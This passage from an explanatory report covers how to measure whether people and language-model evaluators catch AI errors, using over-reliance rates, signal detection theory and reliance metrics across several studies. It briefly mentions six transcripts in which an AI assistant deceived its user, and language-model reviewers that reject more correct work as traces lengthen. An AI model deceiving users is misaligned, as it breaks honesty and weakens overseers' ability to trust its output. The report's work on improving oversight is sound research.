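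But explanations can improve both rates. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants answered LSAT questions with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw explanations written by a language model agreed with 89.2% of the assisting model's right answers and answered correctly on 47.5% of the questions it got wrong. Both figures were the highest of the four groups. Their overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for participants who saw only the model's answer. The 47.5% is a stricter measure than a detection rate, because participants who rejected the model's wrong answer but chose another wrong one got no credit.

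LSAT questions contain everything a reader needs to answer them, so participants could check an explanation against the text. That can't be the whole reason, because Bansal and colleagues used the same kind of question and found no benefit from explanations. The quality of the explanations may also matter.

### Fact-checking with and without a verdict

In the DeepMind fact-checking experiments, Jain and colleagues varied which parts of an AI fact-checker's output people saw. Ten groups of about 72 crowdworkers rated sentences written by Gemini. One group had no AI help. The others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output: its search results, the quotations it selected as evidence, its reasoning about each claim, its verdict, and its confidence. One of these groups saw two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. All the workers could also search the web.

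The results below cover the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. The 45% in the last row follows from the other figures in that row and the fact-checker's own accuracy of 60.5% on these sentences.

| What workers saw | Accuracy where the verdict was right | Accuracy where the verdict was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
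| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

When workers saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, they lost about as much accuracy where it was wrong as they gained where it was right. They did better when they saw only the evidence. Jain and colleagues think this is because the fact-checker is still good at finding relevant pages when it is unsure, but its conclusions are then more likely to be wrong, so workers are better off drawing their own conclusions from the pages.

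However, Jain and colleagues doubt their own method of sorting sentences by whether the fact-checker's verdict was correct. Workers in the evidence group never saw the verdict, and a fact-checker can collect accurate quotations and still draw the wrong conclusion from them, so some sentences in the "wrong" column may have come with good evidence. They say that sorting by whether the displayed information was correct would measure over-reliance more accurately. Without that analysis, misleading evidence may also harm workers' judgments in a way that the 64.0% figure doesn't show.

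This split also differs from the one in the table of four rates, because it sorts sentences by whether the fact-checker was right, whereas a detection rate sorts them by whether the sentence was true. A worker who goes along with a wrong verdict misses an error if the sentence is false and raises a false alarm if it is true. Both count as over-reliance in the "wrong" column, so the drop from 61.5% to about 45% could come mostly from misses, mostly from false alarms or equally from both. An overseer who cares about errors getting through needs accuracy broken down by whether the sentence is true and what the fact-checker's verdict was.

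Showing workers two opposing cases did not help here, though it seemed to in the exam study. Workers were 64.9% accurate, slightly but not significantly below the unaided group, and they did about as well as that group whether the verdict was right or wrong. They may have ignored the text, which was twice as long as in any other condition. The model also had not been trained to argue both sides. In the exam study, participants had no way to check an answer and may have needed the opposing argument more.

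Over-reliance persisted when Jain and colleagues offered some workers a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. When the verdict was wrong, workers offered the bonus who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse than unaided workers offered the same bonus.

Practice changed the results more. In a later round, unaided workers from the same pool scored 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. Evidence alone no longer helped significantly on the low-confidence sentences, and the display with verdict and confidence significantly lowered accuracy. Conditional rates don't depend arithmetically on the error rate, but they still depend on who the evaluators are and how skilled they are, so a tool that passed a test with novices could lower the same people's accuracy after a few months of practice.

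### When people adopt a suggestion

Some studies measure how often people adopt an AI system's answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, participants answered questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence. They saw the two answers the model rated most likely, each with a short explanation. They adopted a suggestion in 77.0% of cases when the model was right and in 61.0% when it was wrong. The 16-point gap means participants were somewhat selective, but they still followed the model in most cases where it was wrong.

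The 61.0% is not quite an over-reliance rate, for two reasons. First, people who adopted a suggestion on these questions were still correct 22.0% of the time, presumably because the model's second suggestion was sometimes right. Second, adopting a wrong suggestion does harm only if the person would otherwise have answered correctly, and unaided participants got only 19.3% of these questions right. Assisted participants did no worse on average. To tell who changed their mind because of the model, researchers have to record each person's answer before and after the help.

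The paper comes closer to this by comparing the majority answer with and without help on each question. Where neither suggestion was correct, the assisted majority still found the right answer on 18 questions. On another 15, the unassisted majority was right and the assisted majority was wrong. Some of these 15 were subjective, such as interpreting a humorous caption, and the researchers suggest that people may have had an advantage on them but trusted the model too much. Others were tedious, and the researchers think people used the suggestion as a shortcut instead of reasoning carefully. Where one suggestion was correct, the assisted majority accepted it on 24 questions and missed it on 20. In some of those 20, the correct answer was the model's second suggestion, and people may have focused on the first.

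Six of the 24 successes were transcripts in which an AI assistant might have been deceiving its user, and in all six it was. The researchers think the model's suggestion made people look again at behaviour they would have dismissed as harmless. Overseers would want a tool to do this, but six transcripts are too few to estimate how often it happens.

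## Sensitivity and decision threshold

With the tool, the evaluator in the worked example rejects fewer wrong outputs and also fewer correct ones. These two rejection rates alone don't show whether she became worse at spotting errors or only less inclined to reject. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by converting the rates into sensitivity, which measures how well she tells wrong outputs from correct ones, and a decision threshold, which measures how much evidence of error she needs before she rejects.

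Statisticians and psychologists developed signal detection theory in the early 1950s, and psychologists first used it to study perception, such as how well people hear a quiet tone. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists later uses in lie detection, medical diagnosis and industrial inspection. Langer and colleagues propose applying the theory to people who oversee AI systems, with the system's errors as the signal. They argue that oversight can only be effective if people detect errors reliably, so researchers need to know what affects people's sensitivity to errors and their readiness to report them. They include unfair outputs among the errors, but an experimenter must then choose a standard of fairness to determine which outputs are wrong.

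### Two distributions and a cut-off

Suppose the evaluator forms an impression of how wrong each output looks, and these impressions vary along a single scale. Wrong outputs look worse on average than correct ones, but some wrong outputs look fine and some correct ones look suspicious. In its simplest form, the theory assumes that the impressions of wrong outputs and of correct outputs follow two bell curves of equal width. The evaluator picks a cut-off on the scale, called the criterion, and rejects every output that looks worse than that.

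An evaluator's detection rate $H$ is the share of the area under the wrong-output curve that lies beyond her cut-off, and her false-alarm rate $F$ is the same share for the correct-output curve. Moving the cut-off raises both rates or lowers both. She can catch more errors while raising fewer false alarms only if the curves overlap less.

Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion $c$ is the distance from the cut-off to the point midway between the peaks. Both follow from the two rates:

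$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$, $z(0.84) \approx 1$ and $z(0.16) \approx -1$. A $d'$ of 0 means wrong and correct outputs look the same to the evaluator. She leans towards accepting outputs when $c$ is positive and towards rejecting them when $c$ is negative.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
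|---|---|---|
| Detection rate $H$ | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| False-alarm rate $F$ | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| $z(H)$ | 0.25 | −0.52 |
| $z(F)$ | −0.67 | −1.28 |
| Sensitivity $d'$ | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Criterion $c$ | 0.21 | 0.90 |

With the tool, the evaluator demands far more evidence of error before she rejects an output, and she tells wrong outputs from correct ones slightly less well. By a formula in Stanislaw and Todorov, her $d'$ values imply that if she saw one wrong and one correct output side by side, she would correctly identify the wrong one about 74% of the time without the tool and 70% with it.

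The theory also explains her six-point gain in accuracy, all of which she could have achieved without the tool by being more lenient. If she had raised her cut-off until she rejected only 10% of the correct outputs, as she does with the tool, then with a $d'$ of 0.93 she would still have caught about 72 of the 200 wrong outputs, compared with 60 with the tool. Her accuracy would have been 79.2% instead of 78%.

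With 1,000 outputs, and assuming her judgments are independent, the 95% interval for the change in $d'$ runs from a fall of 0.47 to a rise of 0.12, so chance could explain the decline. The change in $c$ is 0.69, with a margin of about 0.15 either way, which is too large for chance to explain. So the data support the claim that she defers to the model more, but they don't establish that the tool damaged her judgment.

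Two equally perceptive people can also differ in accuracy. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) describes a memory test in which half of the faces are old and half are new. One participant calls 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones "old", for an accuracy of 84%. Another calls 98% of the old faces and half of the new ones "old", for an accuracy of 74%. Both have a $d'$ of 2, so their memory is equally good, but the second says "old" more readily.

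It matters whether an evaluator's sensitivity or criterion has changed because the remedies differ. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often detect fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion has changed. Remedies for a changed criterion would not work if the inspectors had lost sensitivity. An evaluator whose criterion has changed may only need clearer instructions about how serious a miss is, but one who has lost sensitivity needs better evidence.

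But we can't tell from $c$ why the evaluator accepts more. It measures the cut-off relative to the two curves, so it falls by the same amount whether she demands less evidence or the readouts make every output look 0.69 standard deviations better to her. Telling her to be stricter fits the first case, but in the second the display probably needs to change.

### The cut-off that costs least

The theory also gives the point at which accepting more outputs stops being a reasonable response to a good model. Measure the evidence $x$ from the midpoint between the two peaks, so that the wrong-output curve peaks at $d'/2$ and the correct-output curve at $-d'/2$. At any $x$, the first curve is $e^{d'x}$ times as high as the second. As before, $p$ is the share of correct outputs, and $C_m$ and $C_f$ are the costs of a miss and a false alarm. The evaluator should reject when accepting has the higher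 expected cost:

$$(1-p)\, e^{d'x}\, C_m > p\, C_f$$

Taking logarithms and solving for $x$ gives the best cut-off:

$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'} \ln\!\left(\frac{p/(1-p)}{C_m/C_f}\right)$$

The term in brackets is the odds that an output is correct divided by the relative cost of a miss. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the same rule in a more general form, with a separate value for each of the four outcomes.

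In the example, the odds that an output is correct are 4 to 1. If a miss and a false alarm count equally, the unaided evaluator's best cut-off is $\ln 4 / 0.93 = 1.49$, far above the 0.21 she uses. At 1.49 she would reject only about 50 outputs, 30 of them wrong, and score 81%, one point better than someone who accepts everything. The tool moves her $c$ to 0.90, closer to the best value, and her errors fall from 280 to 220. If a miss counts as much as four false alarms, the best cut-off is 0. The tool then moves her further from the best value, and her weighted errors rise from 520 to 640.

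The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the relative harm of misses and false alarms that would justify her cut-off. Her cut-off without the tool would be ideal if a miss were about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm, and her cut-off with the tool would be ideal if a miss were about 2.0 times as bad. An organisation that has never quantified the harm of a miss can probably still say which ratio is closer to its view.

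An evaluator who is worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones should give more weight to the model's record. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best cut-off rises to 1.83 when $d'$ is 0.76. It grows without limit as $d'$ approaches 0, because an evaluator who can't tell them apart should accept every output when the model is usually right and a miss is no worse than a false alarm. The best cut-off also rises with the model's accuracy. With 95% of outputs correct and the two errors equally bad, the unaided evaluator's best cut-off would be 3.17, and a miss would have to be 19 times as bad as a false alarm to bring it down to 0.

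So far the evaluator has used one cut-off for all outputs, but a tool readout can justify a different cut-off for each. Douer and Meyer explain that users of a reliable alarm system should need less evidence of their own to declare a problem when the alarm sounds, because a problem is then more likely, and more evidence when it doesn't. Suppose a probe flags 60% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the correct ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the evaluator's. It then flags 120 wrong and 80 correct outputs, and leaves 80 wrong and 720 correct ones unflagged. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the evaluator's best cut-off is −0.44 for flagged outputs and 2.37 for the rest.

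An evaluator who uses the probe well should therefore become stricter about flagged outputs and more lenient about unflagged ones. If she becomes more lenient about both, she is responding to the presence of the tool and ignoring what it shows. Estimating $c$ separately for flagged and unflagged outputs would reveal this, but the experimenter would need many of each. People may also respond too little to what a tool shows. In Douer and Meyer's two laboratory experiments, participants who were poor at classifying relied less than they should have on a system that was much better at it.

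### When the formulas mislead

An evaluator who catches every error has a detection rate of 1, and $z(1)$ is infinite. This often happens in small studies, such as those in which each person judges four wrong answers. A common remedy, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 each to the counts of detections and false alarms, and 1 each to the counts of wrong and correct outputs. Four detections out of four then count as 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. Stanislaw and Todorov report that advocates of the correction apply it to all participants, even those without extreme rates.

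When a study has many more correct outputs than wrong ones, the correction can give a positive $d'$ to someone who shows no ability to tell them apart. Someone who accepts all 1,000 outputs in the example gets a corrected detection rate of 0.5/201 and a corrected false-alarm rate of 0.5/801, which give a $d'$ of 0.42. Most researchers avoid this by setting $d'$ to 0 when both rates are 0 or both are 1. Wixted recommends changing the experiment if extreme rates are common, since they usually mean that the task is too easy or has too few trials.

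Researchers with few trials per person sometimes pool everyone's judgments before calculating the rates, which can also make sensitivity look lower than it is. For example, two evaluators might both have a $d'$ of 2, but one leans heavily towards rejecting, with a detection rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, while the other leans equally towards accepting, with rates of 50% and 2%. Their pooled rates are 74% and 26%, which give a $d'$ of 1.28. A tool that made some evaluators stricter and others more lenient would therefore seem to reduce sensitivity even if each person's sensitivity stayed the same. Stanislaw and Todorov advise pooling only people with similar sensitivity and similar criteria.

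The assumption that the two curves are equally wide is harder to check. If it is false, $d'$ changes whenever the cut-off moves, even if the evaluator's ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones stays the same. In the worked example, if impressions of correct outputs varied about 1.28 times as much as impressions of wrong ones, the evaluator's ability would be the same with and without the tool, and the fall in $d'$ from 0.93 to 0.76 would come entirely from a change in her cut-off. If impressions of wrong outputs varied more than impressions of correct ones, her real loss would be larger than the fall in $d'$ suggests.

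Accept-or-reject verdicts can't show which of these holds, but graded confidence ratings can. Suppose the evaluator rates each output as surely wrong, probably wrong, probably right or surely right. The researcher calculates the detection and false-alarm rates at three cut-offs, first counting only "surely wrong" as a rejection, then also "probably wrong", then everything except "surely right". Plotting the detection rates against the false-alarm rates gives the evaluator's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

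The points should lie on a roughly straight line once the rates are converted with $z$. The line's slope is the standard deviation for correct outputs divided by the standard deviation for wrong ones, so a slope near 1 supports the assumption that the two distributions are equally wide. If the slope isn't near 1, the researcher can report the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't require equal widths and runs from 0.5 for no discrimination to 1 for perfect discrimination. The researcher can also show evaluators a wrong and a correct output together and ask which is wrong. This measures sensitivity without a cut-off, but it can't detect whether a tool makes people accept too many outputs.

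### The exam answers again

Palod and colleagues' participants were equally accurate whether they saw reasoning traces or arguments for and against each answer. Calculating $d'$ and $c$ from the group rates shows how the two conditions differed.

| What participants saw | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Summary of the trace | 0.32 | 0.21 |
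| Argument for the answer | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 0.54 | 0.19 |

Participants with two-sided arguments were about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as participants with traces. Their criterion was almost the same as the answer-only group's, so the arguments against an answer did not make them unusually reluctant to accept it. Participants with traces or one-sided arguments had a more lenient criterion. With about 100 wrong and 100 right answers per group, the margin of error for a difference in $d'$ between two groups is roughly ±0.5, so chance could account for every difference in the $d'$ column. The rates also pool people who may have used very different cut-offs.

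### Word puzzles with and without a recommendation

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used the theory to compare ways of presenting AI help. The 290 online participants saw sets of 16 words, some of them misleading, and judged whether a given theme was present. A control group had no help. One group saw an AI recommendation, another saw the recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and a third could also explore other interpretations. A fourth group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation. The help came from pre-generated GPT-4 outputs, which the researchers calibrated to be right 70% of the time. Each participant did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without.

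Accuracy and $d'$ did not differ significantly between the five groups, but the criterion $c$ did. Compared with the control group, $c$ was lower by 0.19 with a plain recommendation, by 0.34 with an explained one and by 0.21 with a recommendation and exploration. With exploration but no recommendation, the difference was 0.09 and could be due to chance. People who saw a plain recommendation took 28.9 seconds on average to decide, while those who had to explore the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds.

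The signal in this study is a theme that is present, whereas in the worked example it is an output that is wrong. A lower $c$ here means that participants needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. The AI system could also be wrong by missing a theme, so $c$ doesn't measure how readily participants went along with the system or how many of its mistakes they caught. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* comes closer to studying oversight, with two online experiments that applied the theory to people checking information an AI system had extracted.

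The control group's criterion was already strict, with a baseline of 1.16 in Benk and Miller's statistical model, so even after a fall of 0.34 people needed more evidence than a neutral judge would. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, but whether it made decisions worse depends on how often themes were present and how serious each kind of mistake is. Moving from a very strict criterion towards a neutral one may be an improvement.

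The finding that sensitivity stayed the same is also weaker than the finding about the criterion. Each person had only ten test puzzles, so individual estimates of $d'$ are rough and a modest effect could go unnoticed. Sensitivity improved between the two rounds in every group, and most in the group without a recommendation, possibly because people learn more when they work through the evidence themselves. Between the same rounds, the groups with a plain or an explained recommendation lowered their criterion further.

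Prior knowledge of such tasks was associated with higher sensitivity but had no effect on the criterion. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices, but their participants were lay people, so their conclusion may not hold for professional auditors.

### Language models that check other models' work

The five language models that acted as evaluators in *Beyond Accuracy* caught nearly every error regardless of trace length, but they rejected more correct work as traces grew longer. Each of the 19 tasks was a restaurant recommendation that had to satisfy several requirements, such as a low price, good food and good service. The recommendation was either right or broke exactly one requirement. When it broke one, the models were always shown a customer review that revealed the violation. The study collected 4,551 usable judgments.

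The researchers wrote the traces from templates and varied the amount of checking claimed in them. The shortest had four steps, the detailed version went through every requirement, and the last added a claim to have verified the requirement that a wrong recommendation violated. The signal is a flawed recommendation, as in the worked example, so a more negative $c$ means a stronger tendency to reject recommendations.

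| Trace shown | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 75% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 70% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with a false claim of verification | 70% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

These figures pool five very different evaluators. Between no trace and the last version, the share of correct recommendations rejected rose from 58% to 96% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, from 53% to 75% for MiniMax M2.5, and from 37% to 58% for Google's Gemma 3 27B. It barely changed for the two Claude Opus models. The pattern therefore holds for only some evaluators, and a team using one of these models can't infer its behaviour from the average.

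The researchers attribute the whole loss of accuracy to a shift in the criterion because the pooled $d'$ stayed between 2.25 and 2.68. That is doubtful for Qwen3-Next-80B, the worst-affected model. Since $d' = -2\,[c + z(F)]$, its reported criterion and false-alarm rate imply that its $d'$ fell from about 2.2 to about 0.7. Its detection rate was already at the ceiling, so every extra false alarm lowered the estimate. The model may have become more suspicious, or it may have become less able to tell which recommendations were sound. Distinguishing these explanations would require errors hard enough that the model sometimes misses them. The pooled $d'$ has the same weakness, because the five models together missed only about four of the 285 wrong recommendations when they had no trace.

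Part of the problem came from the display, which in half of the trials did not show which restaurant the review excerpts described. This can happen when software groups all complaints about price in one panel. Adding the restaurant's name cut the odds of wrongly rejecting a correct recommendation to about a third of what they were without it. With the most elaborate trace, the rate of these false alarms fell from 96% to 65% for Qwen3-Next-80B and from 58% to 30% for Gemma.

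The models' stated reasons fit this. Without the names, they explained about 60% of their false alarms by saying that they could not tell which restaurant a review was about. With the names, they no longer gave that reason. In about half of the remaining false alarms, the model rejected a recommendation because no review confirmed one of the requirements. Adding the names reduced the effect of trace length but did not remove it, since the three susceptible models still raised more false alarms on longer traces.

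The researchers also calculated how much worse a miss must be than a false alarm for the shift to be worthwhile. With equal numbers of right and wrong recommendations, a detailed trace prevented seven misses per thousand and added 105 false alarms, so a miss would have to be at least 15 times as bad. If 80% of the recommendations were right, as in the worked example, it would have to be at least 60 times as bad.

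### Why the shifts run in opposite directions

Both studies report a drop in $c$, but the drops mean nearly opposite things. In Benk and Miller's study, people became more willing to say that a theme was present, whereas in *Beyond Accuracy*, some models became more willing to say that a recommendation was wrong. If accepting a proposed theme is like approving an output, explanations made people more lenient and traces made those models stricter.

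The difference between people and language models is the obvious explanation, but neither study can test it, because no people judged the restaurant tasks and no models judged the word puzzles. The instructions and the tasks also differed. The researchers told the models that they were independent quality-control reviewers, that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should check its claims against the evidence. Under such instructions, every step in a trace is another claim to verify, and a claim the reviewer can't verify is a reason to reject. Participants in the other study had to solve the puzzle themselves, and Benk and Miller suggest that a recommendation let them save effort, which fits the shorter decision times.

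A language model's criterion may also depend more on the model than on what it is shown. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 44 openly available models on whether using a particular tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, was a good idea. Two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had criteria on opposite sides of neutral, with one reluctant to approve the action and the other too ready. By adjusting a model's internal activations, the researchers could move its criterion without significantly changing its sensitivity. An organisation could perhaps correct an over-strict AI evaluator in the same way, though the study tested decisions to act, not the checking of another model's work.

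They also reversed the question, asking for instance whether using the tool was a mistake, and found that four of 16 models had a strong preference for the answer "No" and a nearly neutral threshold otherwise. An experimenter can run the same check on an AI evaluator by asking in some trials whether an output is right and in others whether it is wrong. A fixed preference for one word could explain why some models in *Beyond Accuracy* rejected so much correct work even without a trace, but not why they rejected more as the traces got longer.

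Dong and colleagues warn against comparing criteria from different tests. The zero point of $c$ lies midway between the two curves, whose positions depend on the examples in the test. When errors are more obvious, the wrong-output curve lies further from the other and the midpoint shifts in the same direction, so the same cut-off gets a lower $c$. The difference between the 1.16 in Benk and Miller's study and the −0.94 in *Beyond Accuracy* is therefore not evidence that one group was stricter. The change in $c$ is informative only between conditions that use the same outputs, and even then it can mislead if the tool changes how the outputs look.

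Neither study gave evaluators readings from a model's internals, and in *Beyond Accuracy* an attentive reviewer could always find the error in the text. When an error isn't visible in the text, a long and reassuring set of readings might lower the detection rate, because the evaluator would have nothing else to check it against.

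## Agreement rates and changes of verdict

The criterion measures how much more readily the evaluator in the worked example accepts outputs with the tool, but not which of her verdicts the tool changed. She may have given up 60 rejections of wrong outputs and gained none, or given up 90 and caught 30 other errors that she would have missed without the readouts. Her detection rate falls from 60% to 30% in both cases, but a team would probably drop the tool in the first case and try to repair it in the second. To tell the cases apart, an experimenter needs two verdicts on the same output, one from before the evaluator sees the readout and one from after.

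### One verdict or two

In a one-stage protocol, the evaluator sees the output and the readout together and gives a single verdict, which is enough to calculate acceptance rates, $d'$ and the criterion. In a two-stage protocol, she judges the output, then sees the readout, then gives a final verdict. The two-stage design comes from research on how people take advice from each other. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used the two-stage design and four used the one-stage design, and some of these used both.

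*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) has a typical study design. Lay people answered 30 science questions each, and doctors made 30 diagnoses each. For each problem, participants first chose an answer alone, then saw a simulated AI system's answer and confidence, and then chose a final answer. Afterward, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10.

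The help in this study was the AI system's answer, so participants could form their own view before seeing it. In a trial of an interpretability tool, the evaluator has to see the model's answer from the start because she is judging it, and the help is the tool's readout.

Giving a first verdict may change how people use the help. Someone who has just rejected an output may not want to contradict herself, and would then switch less often than if she had seen the readout at once. Or the first verdict may make her think the case through before the readout can sway her. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", meaning interfaces that make people think before they accept advice, among the interventions that improved appropriate reliance. None of the experiments in this section tests either effect, because none gives the same help to people with and without a first verdict. This gap matters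 for oversight because evaluators there will usually see the readout alongside the output. People also change their minds on a second look, so a two-stage trial needs some evaluators who give two verdicts without seeing any readout.

Suppose the worked example came from a two-stage trial. The evaluator first accepts 680 outputs and rejects 320. After seeing the readouts, she changes 180 verdicts, all from reject to accept. Of these changes, 120 are right and 60 are wrong.

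### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The agreement fraction is the share of final verdicts that match the model's answer. Accepting an output counts as agreeing with the model, so the evaluator's agreement fraction rises from 68% without the tool to 86% with it. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that, under this measure, people count as relying on an AI system even when they merely reached the same answer. Of the 860 outputs the evaluator finally accepted, 680 were ones they had already accepted without the tool.

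The switch fraction avoids this by counting only outputs on which the evaluator initially disagreed with the model. The evaluator disagreed on 320 outputs and switched on 180 of them, so the switch fraction is 56%. Dividing by all 1,000 outputs instead gives 18%, which is how often the tool changed a verdict.

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves towards the advice when both are numbers:

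$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}|}$$

Suppose the evaluator estimates a 40% chance that an answer is wrong, sees a probe score of 88%, and revises her estimate to 64%. She has moved 24 of the 48 points towards the probe's score, a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the score, and 1 means she adopted it. The calculation assumes that the score is on the same scale as her estimate, but answers that a probe scores at 88% are not necessarily wrong 88% of the time.

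None of these measures shows whether a change was right. If all 180 of the evaluator's switches had been on correct outputs, her accuracy would have risen from 72% to 90%. If she had instead accepted all 120 of the wrong outputs she first rejected, along with 60 correct ones, her accuracy would have fallen to 66%. Agreement would be 86% and the switch fraction 56% in both cases.

### The eight possible outcomes

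Whether a change of verdict was right depends on the output, the first verdict and the final verdict, which together allow eight outcomes. Raees and Papangelis describe how researchers label these outcomes under three views of reliance. In the table below, the model's output replaces the advice, and the counts come from the worked example.

| Output | First verdict | Final verdict | Count | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
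|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accept | Accept | 80 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Accept | Reject | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Reject | Accept | 60 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Reject | Reject | 60 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
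| Correct | Accept | Accept | 600 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Correct | Accept | Reject | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Correct | Reject | Accept | 120 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Correct | Reject | Reject | 80 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |

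In the traditional view, labels depend only on the output and the final verdict, so a one-stage trial can supply them. These labels give the same over-reliance and under-reliance rates as before, 70% and 10%.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed the appropriateness view in 2023. They argued that the traditional labels don't distinguish someone who recognised good advice from someone whose own answer happened to match it. They therefore count only the four outcomes in which the person's first verdict disagreed with the advice.

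The dominance view, which Cabitza and colleagues proposed the same year, describes how technology sways people, for better or worse. It labels each case by whether the final verdict was right and whether the person moved towards the advice, moved away from it or kept the same verdict. In this view, "over-reliance" only means that the person gave up her own verdict for the system's, so it can be beneficial.

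### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

The appropriateness view has two measures. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of mistaken disagreements with the model that the person corrects. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of justified disagreements that she maintains. For an evaluator who accepts or rejects outputs,

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{correct outputs first rejected, then accepted}}{\text{all correct outputs first rejected}} = \frac{120}{200} = 60\%$$

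$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{wrong outputs first rejected and still rejected}}{\text{all wrong outputs first rejected}} = \frac{60}{120} = 50\%$$

The appendix of Raees and Papangelis's review has errors in two formulas. It swaps the numerator and denominator in weight of advice, and it gives RSR the same expression as numerator and denominator, so RSR would always equal 1.

RAIR and RSR have to be read together. An evaluator who switches on every output gets an RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and one who never switches gets the reverse. An evaluator who switches at random on a share $s$ of her rejections has an RAIR of $s$ and an RSR of $1 - s$, so the two add up to 100%. The evaluator in the example has a total of 110%, which means she switched on correct outputs 10 points more often than on wrong ones. With 200 correct and 120 wrong outputs, the margin of error on that difference is about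 11 points, so it could be due to chance rather than judgment.

Random switching is also too easy a benchmark. Suppose the readouts give the evaluator no information and only make her more lenient. She would first give up the rejections she was least sure of, which are more often mistakes than the others. At the false-alarm rate she has with the tool, she would catch about 72 errors instead of 60, as the signal detection calculation showed. Her RAIR and RSR would both be 60%, totaling 120%. A total above 100% therefore doesn't show that the tool helped her tell good outputs from bad, and the evaluator's 110% is lower than she could have reached through leniency alone.

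Researchers also use "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" for rates with different denominators. The worked example has three values for each.

| Outputs in the denominator | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong outputs, or all correct ones | 140 of 200 (70%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Wrong or correct outputs that she first rejected | 60 of 120 (50%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| All outputs that she first rejected | 60 of 320 (19%) | 80 of 320 (25%) |

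The first row gives the traditional rates. The second gives the rates Srinivasan and Thomason use, which are 100% minus RSR for over-reliance and 100% minus RAIR for under-reliance if there are only two possible answers. The third uses the formulas in Raees and Papangelis's appendix. The evaluator's over-reliance rate is far higher than her under-reliance rate in the first row, but slightly lower in the third.

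In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, doctors who had disagreed with the AI system switched to its wrong diagnosis 26% of the time when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected its correct diagnoses 68% of the time, compared with 40% otherwise. Each problem had four possible diagnoses, so a doctor who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the system's wrong diagnosis also counted as over-relying, although her accuracy did not change. RSR would leave that case out. These figures are associations, because doctors who trust a system more may differ in other ways. But the researchers then changed the display according to the reported trust, showing arguments against the system's answer when trust was high and for it when trust was low. This cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and raised accuracy by up to 20%.

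RAIR and RSR can also rest on very few cases. If a participant judges four wrong answers and rejects two of them at first, her RSR can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If she accepts all four, her RSR is undefined. The measures also depend on which outputs a person first rejects. Someone who starts out rejecting nearly everything will have many obvious mistakes to correct, so she can reach a high RAIR more easily than someone who rejects only doubtful outputs. Two groups can therefore be compared safely only if participants were randomly assigned and both groups gave their first verdicts under the same conditions. Both measures also score reliance by its outcome, which mixes how often people follow the model with how well they choose when to follow it.

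### What researchers measure

Raees and Papangelis selected 22 peer-reviewed experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour from 729 search results. Ten took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Over-reliance was the most common measure after accuracy, reported in 13 studies. Ten studies reported RAIR, nine RSR, eight under-reliance, eight the agreement fraction and about eight the switch fraction. The review excluded experiments that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching, so those three measures are probably more common in the wider field than these counts suggest.

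Five studies reported accuracy on the items where the person first disagreed with the AI system. For the evaluator in the example, this accuracy rises from 120 of 320 (37.5%) to 180 of 320 (56%). But 200 of these 320 outputs were correct, so she would have reached 62.5% by switching every time. Deferring to the model raises this measure, like overall accuracy, whenever the person is wrong in most of the disagreements.

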